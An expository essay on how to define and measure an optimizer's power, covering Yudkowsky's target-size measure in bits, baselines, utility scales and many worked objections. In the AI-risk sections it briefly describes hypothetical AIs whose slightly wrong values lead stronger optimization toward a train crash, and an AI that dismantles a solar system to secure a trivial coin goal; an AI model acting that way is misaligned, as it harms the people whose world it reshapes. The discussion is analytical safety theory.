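# Optimization Strength: Whether a More Powerful Optimizer Achieves More, and How to Define Its Power

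## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An optimizer is a system or process that moves the world toward outcomes ranked higher by some preference ordering. A chess program is an optimizer because it steers games toward positions in which it has won. Natural selection is also an optimizer in an extended sense, because it fills the world with organisms that reproduce well. People who study AI often call one optimizer stronger or more powerful than another, and many of their predictions about advanced AI depend on that comparison. But optimization strength has no settled definition. Even an optimizing system has no accepted formal definition yet, according to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of agents. The page adds that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

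Two imaginary agents show why it is hard to compare the power of optimizers. One solves a thousand easy puzzles an hour, while the other solves one puzzle a year, always one that nobody else can solve. Which agent is more powerful depends on what "powerful" means, and it could mean at least four things.

It could mean how many outcomes the agent brings about, in which case the quick agent wins by 8.76 million to one over a year of continuous work. It could mean how hard the outcomes are, and then the slow agent wins, because the quick one would never solve the puzzle that takes the slow one a year. ("Hard" is ambiguous too. Random typing has about one chance in ten billion of producing a given ten-digit number, yet a pocket calculator produces the right one at once.) It could also mean how fast the agent works. The quick agent takes 3.6 seconds per puzzle and the slow one takes a year, but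 their puzzles differ, so this comparison doesn't show how long the slow agent would need for an easy one.

It could also mean how much the agent gets from a given effort. Suppose the quick agent draws 20 kilowatts and the slow one 200 watts. The quick agent then uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours per puzzle, and the slow one 1,752. Over the year, however, the quick agent uses a hundred times as much electricity. So even this sense of the word gives two rankings, depending on whether we measure electricity use per puzzle or per year.

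Engineers who design optimization algorithms have long judged them by several measures. A commenter on Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), an early attempt at a formal definition, listed the usual ones as the number of trials, the time taken, the resources used and the quality of the solution. Most of the proposals discussed here instead use a single number, defined with a few concepts from decision theory and information theory.

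### Outcomes and their ranking

The outcome space is the set of outcomes that count as possible. A gardener's season, for example, might have five: no crop, a poor crop, a fair one, a good one, or one that wins the village prize. The prize crop is then one outcome in five. If "no crop" is split into four outcomes (frost, blight, hail, and drought), the prize crop becomes one in eight, though nothing in the garden has changed. Anyone who measures an achievement by counting outcomes therefore has to justify how they divide up the outcomes.

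A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but does not measure how much better one is than another. It is enough to determine which of two finished seasons was better. A gardener who must feed a family from the plot and one who cares only about the prize can have the same ordering, even if they value the differences between outcomes differently.

An ordering of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose early planting brings a 40% chance of no crop and a 60% chance of the prize, while late planting brings a 30% chance of a poor crop and a 70% chance of a good one. The ordering ranks the prize first, then a good crop, a poor crop and no crop, so early planting can lead to either the best outcome or the worst. The ordering doesn't show whether the chance of the prize makes up for the risk of no crop. Altair posed this choice, with letters for the outcomes, in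 a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures.

### Utility, and why its units are arbitrary

A utility function supplies the missing information by giving each outcome a number. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If the five crops have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, early planting has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and late planting has 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4, so the gardener should plant early. If the best crop's utility were 3.5 instead of 5, early planting would drop to 2.1 and late planting would be better, even though the ordering of the five crops would be the same.

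The numbers come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices among gambles satisfy some fairly weak consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. But the function's zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If we multiply all the gardener's utilities by 10 and add 100, they become 100, 110, 120, 130 and 150. Early planting then has an expected utility of 130 and late planting 124, and the gardener still makes the same choice, here and in every other gamble over these crops.

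Changing the scale does change how many percent better one plan is than another. Early planting was 25% better than late planting on the old numbers (3.0 against 2.4) and is about 5% better on the new ones. Both figures are meaningless. Only ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. On either scale, the step from a good crop to the prize is twice the step from a fair crop to a good one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore treats with suspicion any measure of optimization whose result depends on the choice of zero or unit, as the results of many tempting formulas do. Altair was less sure that the zero is arbitrary. He observed that nobody would put a stubbed toe at 1,000,000 units of utility and a new car at 1,002,000, and he wondered whether having no resources at all might mark a natural zero.

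### Baselines, bits and KL divergence

To credit the gardener with anything, one needs to know what the plot would have done alone. The baseline distribution gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did not act. Suppose a neglected plot yields no crop with probability 1/2, a poor crop with 1/4, a fair one with 1/8, and a good one or a prize crop with 1/16 each. With the original utilities its expected utility comes to exactly 1.0, against 3.0 for early planting. (Absence is easy to stipulate for a gardener. For natural selection, or for a forest fire, it is far from clear what one should imagine away.)

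Small probabilities are awkward to compare, so most of the proposals convert them into bits. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, or the number of times 1 must be halved to reach it. A probability of 1/2 is 1 bit, 1/16 is 4 bits, and about one in a million is 20 bits. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add. If a neglected plot yields a prize crop with probability 1/16, two independent plots both do so with probability 1/256, or 8 bits.

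Adding bits across puzzles greatly affects how the two puzzle-solvers compare. If each easy puzzle has four possible answers, a blind guess is right with probability 1/4, so solving one is worth 2 bits and solving a thousand is worth 2,000. If the yearly puzzle has 2<sup>200</sup> possible answers, solving it is worth 200 bits. The quick agent then matches the slow agent's whole year after a hundred puzzles, which take it six minutes. Whether anyone should rank agents by adding bits this way is one of the main points in dispute.

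KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a measure of how far one whole distribution lies from another. For a baseline *p* and a new distribution *q* it is

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

To calculate the divergence, one takes the logarithm of each outcome's new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. If the garden has only two outcomes, some crop and no crop, each with a baseline probability of 1/2, a gardener who raises the chance of a crop to 0.9 produces a divergence of 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.8) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If a crop were certain, the divergence would be 1 bit. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats instead of bits, and 0.53 bits is about 0.37 nats.

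The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping *p* and *q* gives 0.74 bits. More important here, KL divergence does not account for preferences. A vandal who raises the chance of *no* crop to 0.9 also scores 0.53 bits. KL divergence measures how much someone has changed the odds, but judging whether the change was an improvement requires a preference ordering or a utility function.

### Why people concerned with AI want a measure

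The question in its present form goes back to two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on the risks of AI. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted to discuss what makes an AI dangerous or useful without first settling whether it is "really" intelligent. A wholly mechanical AI might still output a series of actions that kills everyone, while an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future toward outcomes it ranks highly could do little harm or good. In that post, and again six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed scoring an optimizer by how unlikely chance would be to do as well. What "powerful" should cover was disputed from the start. One commenter objected that if a measure ignores time, resources and the number of candidates examined, the top score will usually go to exhaustive search, which tries every candidate.

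Theorists have since built explicit models in which danger grows with a quantity of this kind. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with an adjustable parameter, *k*, for its "optimizing power". At *k* = 0, each state keeps its baseline probability. As *k* rises, probability shifts toward the states the agent values. In one version of the model, the agent multiplies each state's baseline probability by *e* to the power of *k* times the state's value, then rescales the results to sum to one.

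Their small example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a train crash, at 0. The agent values the first three as humans do but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the crash has a probability of 25% and the expected value to humans is 0.5. At *k* = 1 these figures barely change, to 31% and 0.49. At *k* = 10 they are 70% and 0.26, while the expected value to the agent has risen from 0.75 to 0.96. The agent's values are the same throughout, but the error in them does more harm as *k* increases.

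However, *k* exists only in the model, which gives no procedure for measuring it in an actual AI system. The problem with units also applies to *k*, since doubling all the agent's utilities has the same effect in this formula as doubling *k*. The paper can avoid that problem at the junction because it puts both sets of values on a common scale from 0 to 1.

Other recent arguments also rely on a quantity that can grow, but it may not be the same one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. Under those conditions, they argue, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields valuable results. This advice assumes that capability comes in amounts.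 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies how a proxy objective diverges from the true goal in the limit of strong optimization pressure. Capability is what an agent could bring about if it tried, and pressure is how hard a process selects for a goal on a particular occasion, so a warning against "more optimization" can refer to an increase in either.

More strength, on any measure, does not guarantee more harm either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof of this. Suppose an agent maximizes a flawed score that is within ε of the true score for every available policy. The policy it picks does at least as well on the flawed score as the best policy does. The flawed score can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best policy by at most ε, so the true loss is at most 2ε. If ε is 0.01, a perfect optimizer loses at most 0.02. The junction example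 lacks this protection because the agent's values are exact for three settings but off by 1.0 for the crash, which is the setting that stronger optimization favors.

Attempts to turn the 2008 idea into a definition have had different aims. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that improbability measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Later that year, Altair wanted a measure that is positive whenever expected utility is rising. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) sought a definition to use in arguments about risk, and reported that the index of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, led only to explanations in equally vague terms. Armstrong replied that the concept was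 a good informal one if not taken too literally.

Later writers were more ambitious but not much more successful. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took Claude Shannon's information theory as its model, because that theory gave a vague everyday notion a unit that works in every setting, but it ended without finding a comparable measure for optimization. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) questioned whether a preference ordering alone is enough to measure optimization power, because agents whose results are uncertain seem impossible to compare without assigning numbers to the outcomes.

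## Optimization power as the smallness of the target hit

Good outcomes are usually a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so Yudkowsky proposed to measure an optimizer's power by how small a target it hits. His example in 2008 was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle of any kind, and even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The Corolla isn't optimal, because a few arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical, but its designers still hit a very small target.

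### From a ranking to a number

To find an optimizer's score, first rank the possible outcomes by its preference ordering. Next, take the outcome that happened and add up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high, including the one that happened. Finally, take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum. If *p* is the baseline distribution and *x* is the outcome that happened, the optimization power is

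$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\,\succeq\,x}p(y)$$

where the sum runs over every outcome *y* that ranks level with *x* or above it.

Yudkowsky's simplest version just counts outcomes, as though all were equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the baseline probabilities, so that 2 bits means a one-in-four chance of doing as well with no optimizer at work. Both versions give the same scores when the outcomes really are equally likely. With eight such outcomes, the scores are:

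| Outcome reached | Outcomes at least as good | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Each additional bit of optimization power corresponds to a target half the size. With eight ranked outcomes, moving from second best to best therefore adds 1 bit, as much as moving four places from worst to fourth best.

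Outcomes that tie with the one reached count as part of the target, so ties lower the score. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates this with an optimizer that wants three coins to show as many heads as possible. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads. With twenty coins, all heads score 20 bits, but a single tail lowers the score to about 15.6, because 21 sequences have at least nineteen heads.

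The score depends only on the outcome the optimizer achieves. When Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure, raised the complaint about exhaustive search in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong replied that such a search gets the top score only if it has time to finish. If someone will smash the machine in a year unless it has produced something, and its search finds nothing in that time, it scores zero. On this reading, the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm on its own.

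### The score as surprise

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky interpreted the number in Bayesian terms, as how surprised someone would be by such a good outcome if they believed no optimizer was present.

Statisticians use the same transformation. A P-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis under test and all the background assumptions are correct. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting it into an "S-value", which is minus its base-2 logarithm. They explain that a result with an S-value of *s* bits is as surprising as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual threshold for statistical significance, a P-value of 0.05, corresponds to only 4.3 bits. In Yudkowsky's measure, the hypothesis under test is that no optimizer was at work, and "at least as extreme"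 means "at least as high in the preference ordering".

Some readers found it odd to define power by surprise. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that someone who wrote an optimization algorithm, and so knew where it would end up, would have to conclude that it wasn't optimizing. Altair replied that the surprise is always relative to the belief that no optimizer is present, whatever the observer actually believes. Another reply used a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have been tidy without the robot with probability 1/2048, the robot's work scores 11 bits. The robot's builder may be certain that it will succeed, and the score is still 11 bits, because it depends only on beliefs about the room without a robot. (Which beliefs those should be is the subject of "What would have happened without the optimizer".)

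A high score does not prove an optimizer was at work. A two-headed coin tossed thirty times scores 30 bits if the target is all heads. Yudkowsky argued that we don't need to say the coin wants to come up heads, because we can predict just as much by saying that it always does. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps that lead to it, as with a chess program that will surely beat us by moves we can't foresee.

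The preference ordering could also be made up to fit the outcome. Any string of thirty coin tosses looks like a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to compare message lengths. A description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than it takes up itself. Specifying an arbitrary string of thirty tosses as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the tosses, so assuming a mind explains nothing.

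### Surprise is only half of the evidence

Yudkowsky added that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", and that highly optimized events are therefore strong evidence of optimizers. A commenter answered that this repeats a familiar mistake about P-values. Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual event if there was an optimizer divided by its probability if there wasn't. The measure instead gives the probability, without an optimizer, of the actual event *or anything better*. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit result. A result that good occurs by chance only once in 1,024 tries, yet we can conclude that no optimizer produced it.

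The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's claim would hold if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. A short calculation shows that this is nearly right. Suppose the outcomes are finely graded and an optimizer, if there is one, is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. The likelihood ratio for a result of *b* bits is then

$$\frac{2^{b}}{100\ln 2}\approx\frac{2^{b}}{69}$$

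Each extra bit of optimization power doubles the odds in favor of an optimizer, as Yudkowsky wanted. But not knowing how powerful the optimizer would be subtracts a fixed amount, about 6 bits, from the evidence. A 20-bit result favors an optimizer by about 15,000 to 1, while a 3-bit result counts against one by almost 9 to 1.

Yudkowsky had allowed for this kind of objection. He wrote that some of the evidence is used up in establishing that there is an optimizer and in inferring its target and power, and that only the rest is a net gain. So his fuller account survives the objection, but the remark about plugging the number directly into an update does not. Rafi and Greenland restrict S-values in the same way, holding that they measure information against a hypothesis and never support for a rival. A large S-value could result from the failure of any background assumption, so a high optimization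 score may show only that the baseline was wrong.

The measure can still describe what an optimizer achieved, even if it doesn't establish that there was an optimizer. If we already know that an archer was aiming at the target, we can ask how small a target she hit.

### The link to entropy

In information theory, entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. Someone who knows only that one of eight equally likely outcomes occurred has 3 bits of entropy. If they learn that the outcome was second best or better, two possibilities remain and their entropy falls to 1 bit. This 2-bit reduction equals the score of the second-best outcome, so Yudkowsky described the score as negentropy (negative entropy) relative to a preference ordering.

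The link also holds for unequal probabilities if we use KL divergence. If we delete from the baseline distribution every outcome worse than the one reached, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the baseline equals the optimization power. The preference ordering, which KL divergence alone leaves out, determines which outcomes we delete.

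An optimizer can keep reducing entropy relative to its preferences, even though physical entropy can't decrease overall. Yudkowsky imagined a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, whose setting nobody knows. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that a bit of entropy go elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Because nobody cares about the photon, the world is one bit better off relative to human preferences, although its physical entropy hasn't fallen. An agent that cared as much about every stray photon as about the switch could never make a net gain.

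The analogy with entropy fails when an optimizer produces a gamble instead of a definite outcome, a problem covered in the section "Measures that count how much better an outcome is".

### When bits add

Bits are an attractive unit because they add across independent problems, as with the two garden plots. Someone could measure an optimizer's work in each part of the world separately, then add up the results.

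However, whether the bits from separate problems add up depends on how their combined outcomes are compared. Suppose an agent faces two separate problems with eight equally likely outcomes each. It gets the best outcome on the first problem and the second best on the other, for 3 bits and 2 bits. Of the 64 possible pairs of outcomes, only two are at least as good on *each* problem, and 2/64 gives the expected 5 bits. But the agent may also rank the pairs themselves. If it ranks them by the sum of their places (first, second and so on), then second best on the first problem and best on the other ranks equally with the result it got. That makes three pairs at least as good as the result, and 3/64 gives only 4.4 bits.

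The gap can become very large. If an agent gets the fourth-best outcome on each of a hundred such problems, each result scores 1 bit, and the sum is 100 bits. But if the agent cares about its total across all the problems, a random chooser would match that total about once in 65 attempts, which is only 6 bits. The random chooser does better on some problems and worse on others, so its total is often only a little behind.

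Bits therefore add exactly when the agent gets the best possible outcome on every problem, or when we insist on matching it problem by problem. Otherwise the sum of the separate scores can greatly overstate how improbable the whole achievement was. (Whether running an optimizer again makes it stronger is a further dispute, covered in "More outcomes, lucky outcomes and attainable outcomes".)

### Zero bits and the score of chance

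One would expect a process that doesn't optimize at all to score zero, but it doesn't. Suppose something picks one of the eight outcomes at random. Its average score is the average of the last column of the table:

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log_2\frac{8}{k}=3-\frac{\log_2 8!}{8}\approx 1.09\text{ bits}$$

As the number of distinct outcomes grows, the average score from chance approaches log<sub>2</sub>*e*, or about 1.44 bits. Ties between outcomes lower this average. If the goal is to get as many heads as possible from three coins, chance averages 0.82 bits. If the goal is a single outcome out of eight and the others are equally bad, chance averages 0.375 bits. Because the average varies, we can't correct the scale by subtracting one constant from every score.

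The worst possible outcome scores 0, the lowest score on this scale. A saboteur who reliably brings about the worst of the eight outcomes therefore scores 0, about one bit less than a process that does nothing in particular. A single result of 1 bit is no sign of optimization, since half of all random picks do at least as well. This offset of about one bit hardly matters for scores of 50 or 100 bits, but it can be larger than the whole effect when the optimizer is weak.

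Altair noticed the problem in a footnote to his *Draft*. He felt that an average state should score zero and the worst state should score less than zero. He compared the score to voltage, which is meaningful only between two points, although engineers choose one point to call zero for convenience. His solution was "relative optimization", the score of the final state minus the score of the starting state. An optimizer that moves the world from its fourth-best state to its best scores 2 bits, one that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and one that makes it worse scores a negative number.

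This fixes the sign, but the result now depends on where the optimizer started. An agent that finds the world already in its best state can't get any credit. Progress toward a goal also gets no credit until it changes the state's rank. Altair gives the example of a rocket that must bring samples home from another planet. His ordering treats every state without the samples safely on Earth as equally bad. A state with the samples in a working rocket on the launch pad therefore ranks no higher than one where an explosion has destroyed them, and the agent gets credit only when the samples land.

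### The printer and the size of the space

Suppose an agent must print a whole number, zero or above, and wants it to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. If its printer has room for ten digits, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible outcomes and the score is 33.2 bits. On a twenty-digit printer, the same obvious answer scores 66.4 bits, twice as many, though the agent has done nothing more.

Tyler had raised the general complaint in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. His example was the search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. He said it probably makes no difference whether one searches the programs smaller than 1 gigabyte or those smaller than 10. But if all programs count equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of any given solution. Tyler added that many real search spaces have no upper limit, so simple counting gives no score for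 them.

The objection is right about total scores but is weaker against comparisons. The longer numbers all rank at the bottom, so adding them raises every old outcome's score by the same 33.2 bits. An agent that prints 7 scores 30.2 bits on the small printer and 63.4 on the large one, which is 3 bits behind an agent that prints 0 in both cases. Adding bad outcomes therefore doesn't change the gap between two agents on the same problem. It does change their distance from chance, because a random number still averages about 1.44 bits on both printers. It also undermines comparisons between different problems, since adding enough bad outcomes to either one can raise its scores by any amount.

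Using the printer's behavior without the agent as the baseline would remove the difficulty. If the printer would print 0 half the time on its own, then printing 0 counts as 1 bit, however many digits are available. Simple counting amounts to assuming that the printer, without the agent, would fill every available digit at random.

### Ten million identical bits, or a song

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks in which a machine must output ten million bits. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song, which would last a little over a minute at a common bitrate.

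The first task has two solutions out of 2<sup>10,000,000</sup>, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The song has many more solutions, so it scores less. If there are a million times as many, it scores about 20 bits less; if there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> pleasant songs of that length, it scores nine million bits. The measure therefore ranks the first task above the song, even though a few lines of code solve the first task and composing a song takes much more of what people call intelligence.

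Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader has already solved it without noticing. A person sees at once that a short program will do, and inventing that program takes no apparent effort. But if we were submitting random strings to a black box that answered only "right" or "wrong", the first task would be harder. (He called it the "alternating-bits" problem, but strict alternation would also have two solutions and therefore the same score.) One can also imagine a mind that sings MP3 files easily but struggles over each of the identical bits.

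Yudkowsky concluded that people judge "impressiveness", a more complex notion that we should define in terms of optimization power. They judge it relative to a base level of ability. A solution that is obvious to a human may be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find, but the human gives it a high probability from the start and so isn't surprised by it. In 2008, Yudkowsky used this to explain why many people saw no progress in AI at all. They compared machines with solutions obvious to humans, and the machines fell short.

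Impressiveness also adds up differently from optimization power. Someone who sees that one simple program will produce a thousand solutions gives no more credit for all of them than for writing the program. Yudkowsky's example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was a single achievement for its programmers but had to optimize anew in each game.

This is a good answer for the identical bits, because the score correctly measures how hard the task is for blind search, and our intuition concerns a different kind of search. But if a trivial program can earn ten million bits, we can't use bits to judge which of two machines is more capable unless their tasks are the same. One commenter suggested measuring performance over a class of problems with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to whatever short programs can produce. If a 200-bit program prints ten million zeros, the zeros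 have a probability of at least 2<sup>-200</sup> under such a prior and can score no more than 200 bits. A song presumably needs a longer program and would score higher, which matches our intuition, but the ranking then comes from the choice of prior.

The reply works less well on a pair of problems that a commenter posed under *How to measure optimisation power*. The first is to find the number that must be added to *x* to give *z*, which is subtraction. The second is satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If each problem has one correct answer among 2<sup>100</sup> candidates, a random guess is equally unlikely to be correct for either, and each solution scores 100 bits. A pocket calculator does the subtraction instantly, but no known method solves every satisfiability problem in a reasonable time.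 A machine that could would be far more powerful than a calculator.

Yudkowsky's black box would make the two problems equally hard, but only by hiding the numbers and the formula from the solver. Once the solver can see them, the problems differ in difficulty on every ordinary computer, whoever programs it, so the difference doesn't depend on human psychology. At least part of what he called impressiveness is therefore about computation, and a theory of how humans think would not explain that part.

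Yudkowsky had a stronger position against a similar objection about terrain. A commenter imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. A climber that always walks uphill reaches the top of the single hill but gets stuck on a minor peak among the many. Finding the highest point scores the same in both landscapes, though the second seems to require a better optimizer. Yudkowsky answered that the commenter was trying to measure effort, which depends on the searcher, since one kind of search gets stuck where another succeeds at once. Researchers had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the opening position, and he warned that if ease for the right program meant an absence of optimization, then perfect checkers would require none.

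### Large acts with small scores

The score seems too high in all of these cases, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described one where it seems far too low. An AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) to power an endless check that the coin is really gone, in case it has been tricked. All of this scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin already had about an even chance of not landing heads.

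The AI's preferences distinguish only two outcomes, and the measure leaves out everything the AI doesn't care about, including a dismantled solar system. That is awkward for a measure meant to support arguments about dangerous AI. "Impressiveness" doesn't help here, because nobody doubts that the feat was hard. Yudkowsky also offered a variant that might do better. If we know an optimizer's utility function, we can ask how few of all possible *plans* have an expected utility at least as high as the plan it chose. Very few plans make it as close to certain that the coin is gone, so this plan could score many bits. But the high score would come from the AI's extreme caution, and what happened to everyone else would still not count.

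In a last case, from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent can press one of two buttons with equal effort. One brings about the world the agent would most prefer, and the other delivers a taco. If we count all possible worlds, pressing the first scores far more than pressing the second. A commenter thought it wrong to credit the agent with so much power for moving a finger a few inches. Most of the effect comes from the buttons. If the baseline is instead someone who presses one of the two at random, the best world has a probability of 1/2, so choosing it scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0.

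## What would have happened without the optimizer

The case of the two buttons shows how much a score depends on the baseline, and the same is true of ordinary achievements. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict any of the friend's turns but is confident that they will arrive.

Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three ways to go at each, and only one route gets there in time for the flight. A car that turned at random would succeed once in 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, trips, so compared with that car, the friend's success scores 15.8 bits. The same ten turns score 1 bit compared with a tourist with a map who would succeed half the time, and about 0.01 bits compared with a taxi driver who succeeds 99 times in 100.

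Changing the baseline can't reverse the ranking of two drivers on the same trip, because a better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, but it can reverse a comparison between different tasks. Suppose a conjurer gets a volunteer to draw the queen of hearts from a full deck. Chance would do this once in 52 draws, so the trick scores 5.7 bits against random behavior. It scores the same against ordinary people who are trying, because they would do no better than chance. The driver scores 15.8 bits against random behavior, which is more than the conjurer, but 1 bit or less against ordinary people who are trying, which is less than the conjurer.

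A capable baseline also calls for a finer ranking of outcomes. If the only outcomes are catching the flight and missing it, nobody can score more than 0.01 bits against the taxi. But if the visitor also prefers to arrive early, and the friend gets there sooner than nine taxis in ten, the friend scores 3.3 bits.

### Candidate baselines

The simplest baseline assigns every outcome the same probability. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mocked it with a list in which the first outcome is that the laws of physics hold, and each of the others is a different way of breaking them. If there are a million ways to break them, anything that "prefers" unbroken physics scores 20 bits without doing anything. The commenter still accepted equal probabilities where we know the outcomes are equally possible, as with a shuffled deck. Using them to represent ignorance is harder to defend,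 and *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* treats that as an example of an unjustified hack.

Altair's *Draft* instead starts from what the observer knows and spreads the probability as evenly as that knowledge allows. He imagines space probes landing on a planet hidden by cloud, where they roll to the bottoms of craters. Suppose the crater bottoms cover 1/1,024 of the surface. An observer who can't see the craters expects each probe to stay where it lands, so a probe that ends up at a bottom scores 10 bits. An observer with a map of the craters expects the probe to roll downhill, so the same result scores almost nothing.

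Altair's rocket, which must bring samples home from another planet, has several possible baselines. We could assume the samples are equally likely to end up anywhere in the region of space containing both planets. Or we could allow only outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel, or only orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site. Each successive baseline assumes more knowledge and makes a safe return less surprising. Altair conceded that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, because the result depends on what we want to measure it against.

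Another approach is to imagine the optimizer gone or inactive. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats its default distribution as our beliefs about what happens if we don't act, or if we take some default action. The score can vary greatly depending on whether we imagine the optimizer absent, inactive, or taking a default action. If the friend had been out of town, the visitor would have called a taxi, so the friend scores 0.01 bits. If the friend had sat motionless at the wheel while the visitor waited politely, the visitor would have missed the flight. If that were certain, the friend's score would be infinite, and if the visitor still had one chance in a thousand of catching the flight, it would be 10 bits. If the friend's default is to drive to work as usual, and they work at the airport, the score is close to zero again.

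A companion *Draft* on tools for measuring optimization uses the system's own average behavior as the default. It averages the gain in bits over runs from many starting states, then credits a particular run with its gain minus that average. Suppose a bowl has eight equally likely levels, with the lowest ranked best, and a marble always rolls to the lowest. From the highest level it gains 3 bits. The average gain from all eight levels is 1.91 bits, so this run gets credit for 1.09. A marble that starts one level above the bottom gains only 1 bit, so it gets −0.91. The subtraction removes some of the credit for what the bowl does to every marble, but the remaining credit depends only on where the marble started.

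Finally, the baseline can be a person or machine of ordinary ability, such as the tourist or the taxi driver. Yudkowsky uses this kind of baseline to explain "impressiveness" in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It suits everyday comparisons of skill but gives little information about poor performers. If we rank trips by arrival time, anyone slower than the median taxi scores less than 1 bit, whether they are ten minutes slower or a day late. Scores also fall when the baseline improves. Once every tourist has a phone that gives reliable directions, the same drive by the friend scores about 0.01 bits instead of 1.

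### Matching worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong saw a problem with giving an outcome a probability "without the agent". A full description of a world includes whether the agent exists in it. The world where the friend pulls up at the terminal has a baseline probability of zero, because the baseline has no friend in it, and any world with a nonzero baseline probability can't occur once the friend exists. To say that the friend achieved an outcome with a baseline probability of 1/59,049, we must count "visitor at the airport, with the friend" and "visitor at the airport, without the friend" as the same outcome.

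This requires coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states that differ only in ways we have decided to ignore. The grouping is easy for a lift to the airport but much harder for an agent that changes almost everything, because then it isn't clear what "the same world apart from the agent" means.

The preference ordering solves part of the problem. The formula adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, so we don't need to match each world with the agent to a particular world without it. We only need the ordering to rank both kinds of world together, which is simple if the goal is for the visitor to catch the flight.

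What would have happened without the agent is hard to define when the agent's goal concerns itself. Suppose a robot wants only to keep its own battery charged. Worlds without the robot contain no such battery, so if the robot ranks all of them below a world with a charged one, it scores infinitely many bits for sitting on its charger. Comparing it with the same robot standing idle gives a more sensible score, since an idle robot already on its charger would do just as well. We could also compare the agent's policy with other policies, as the section "Separating an agent's skill from its position and resources" explains.

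### Forgetting the driver

The airport example raises a further problem, which Demski (2023) describes in *Meaning and Agency*, an essay on what it takes to see something as an agent. We got 15.8 bits by assuming that the friend turns at random. But the visitor trusts the friend to reach the airport, even without knowing the route. If we sampled trips from the visitor's beliefs, the turns would vary unpredictably and the car would still arrive almost every time. Measured against those beliefs, the friend scores close to zero.

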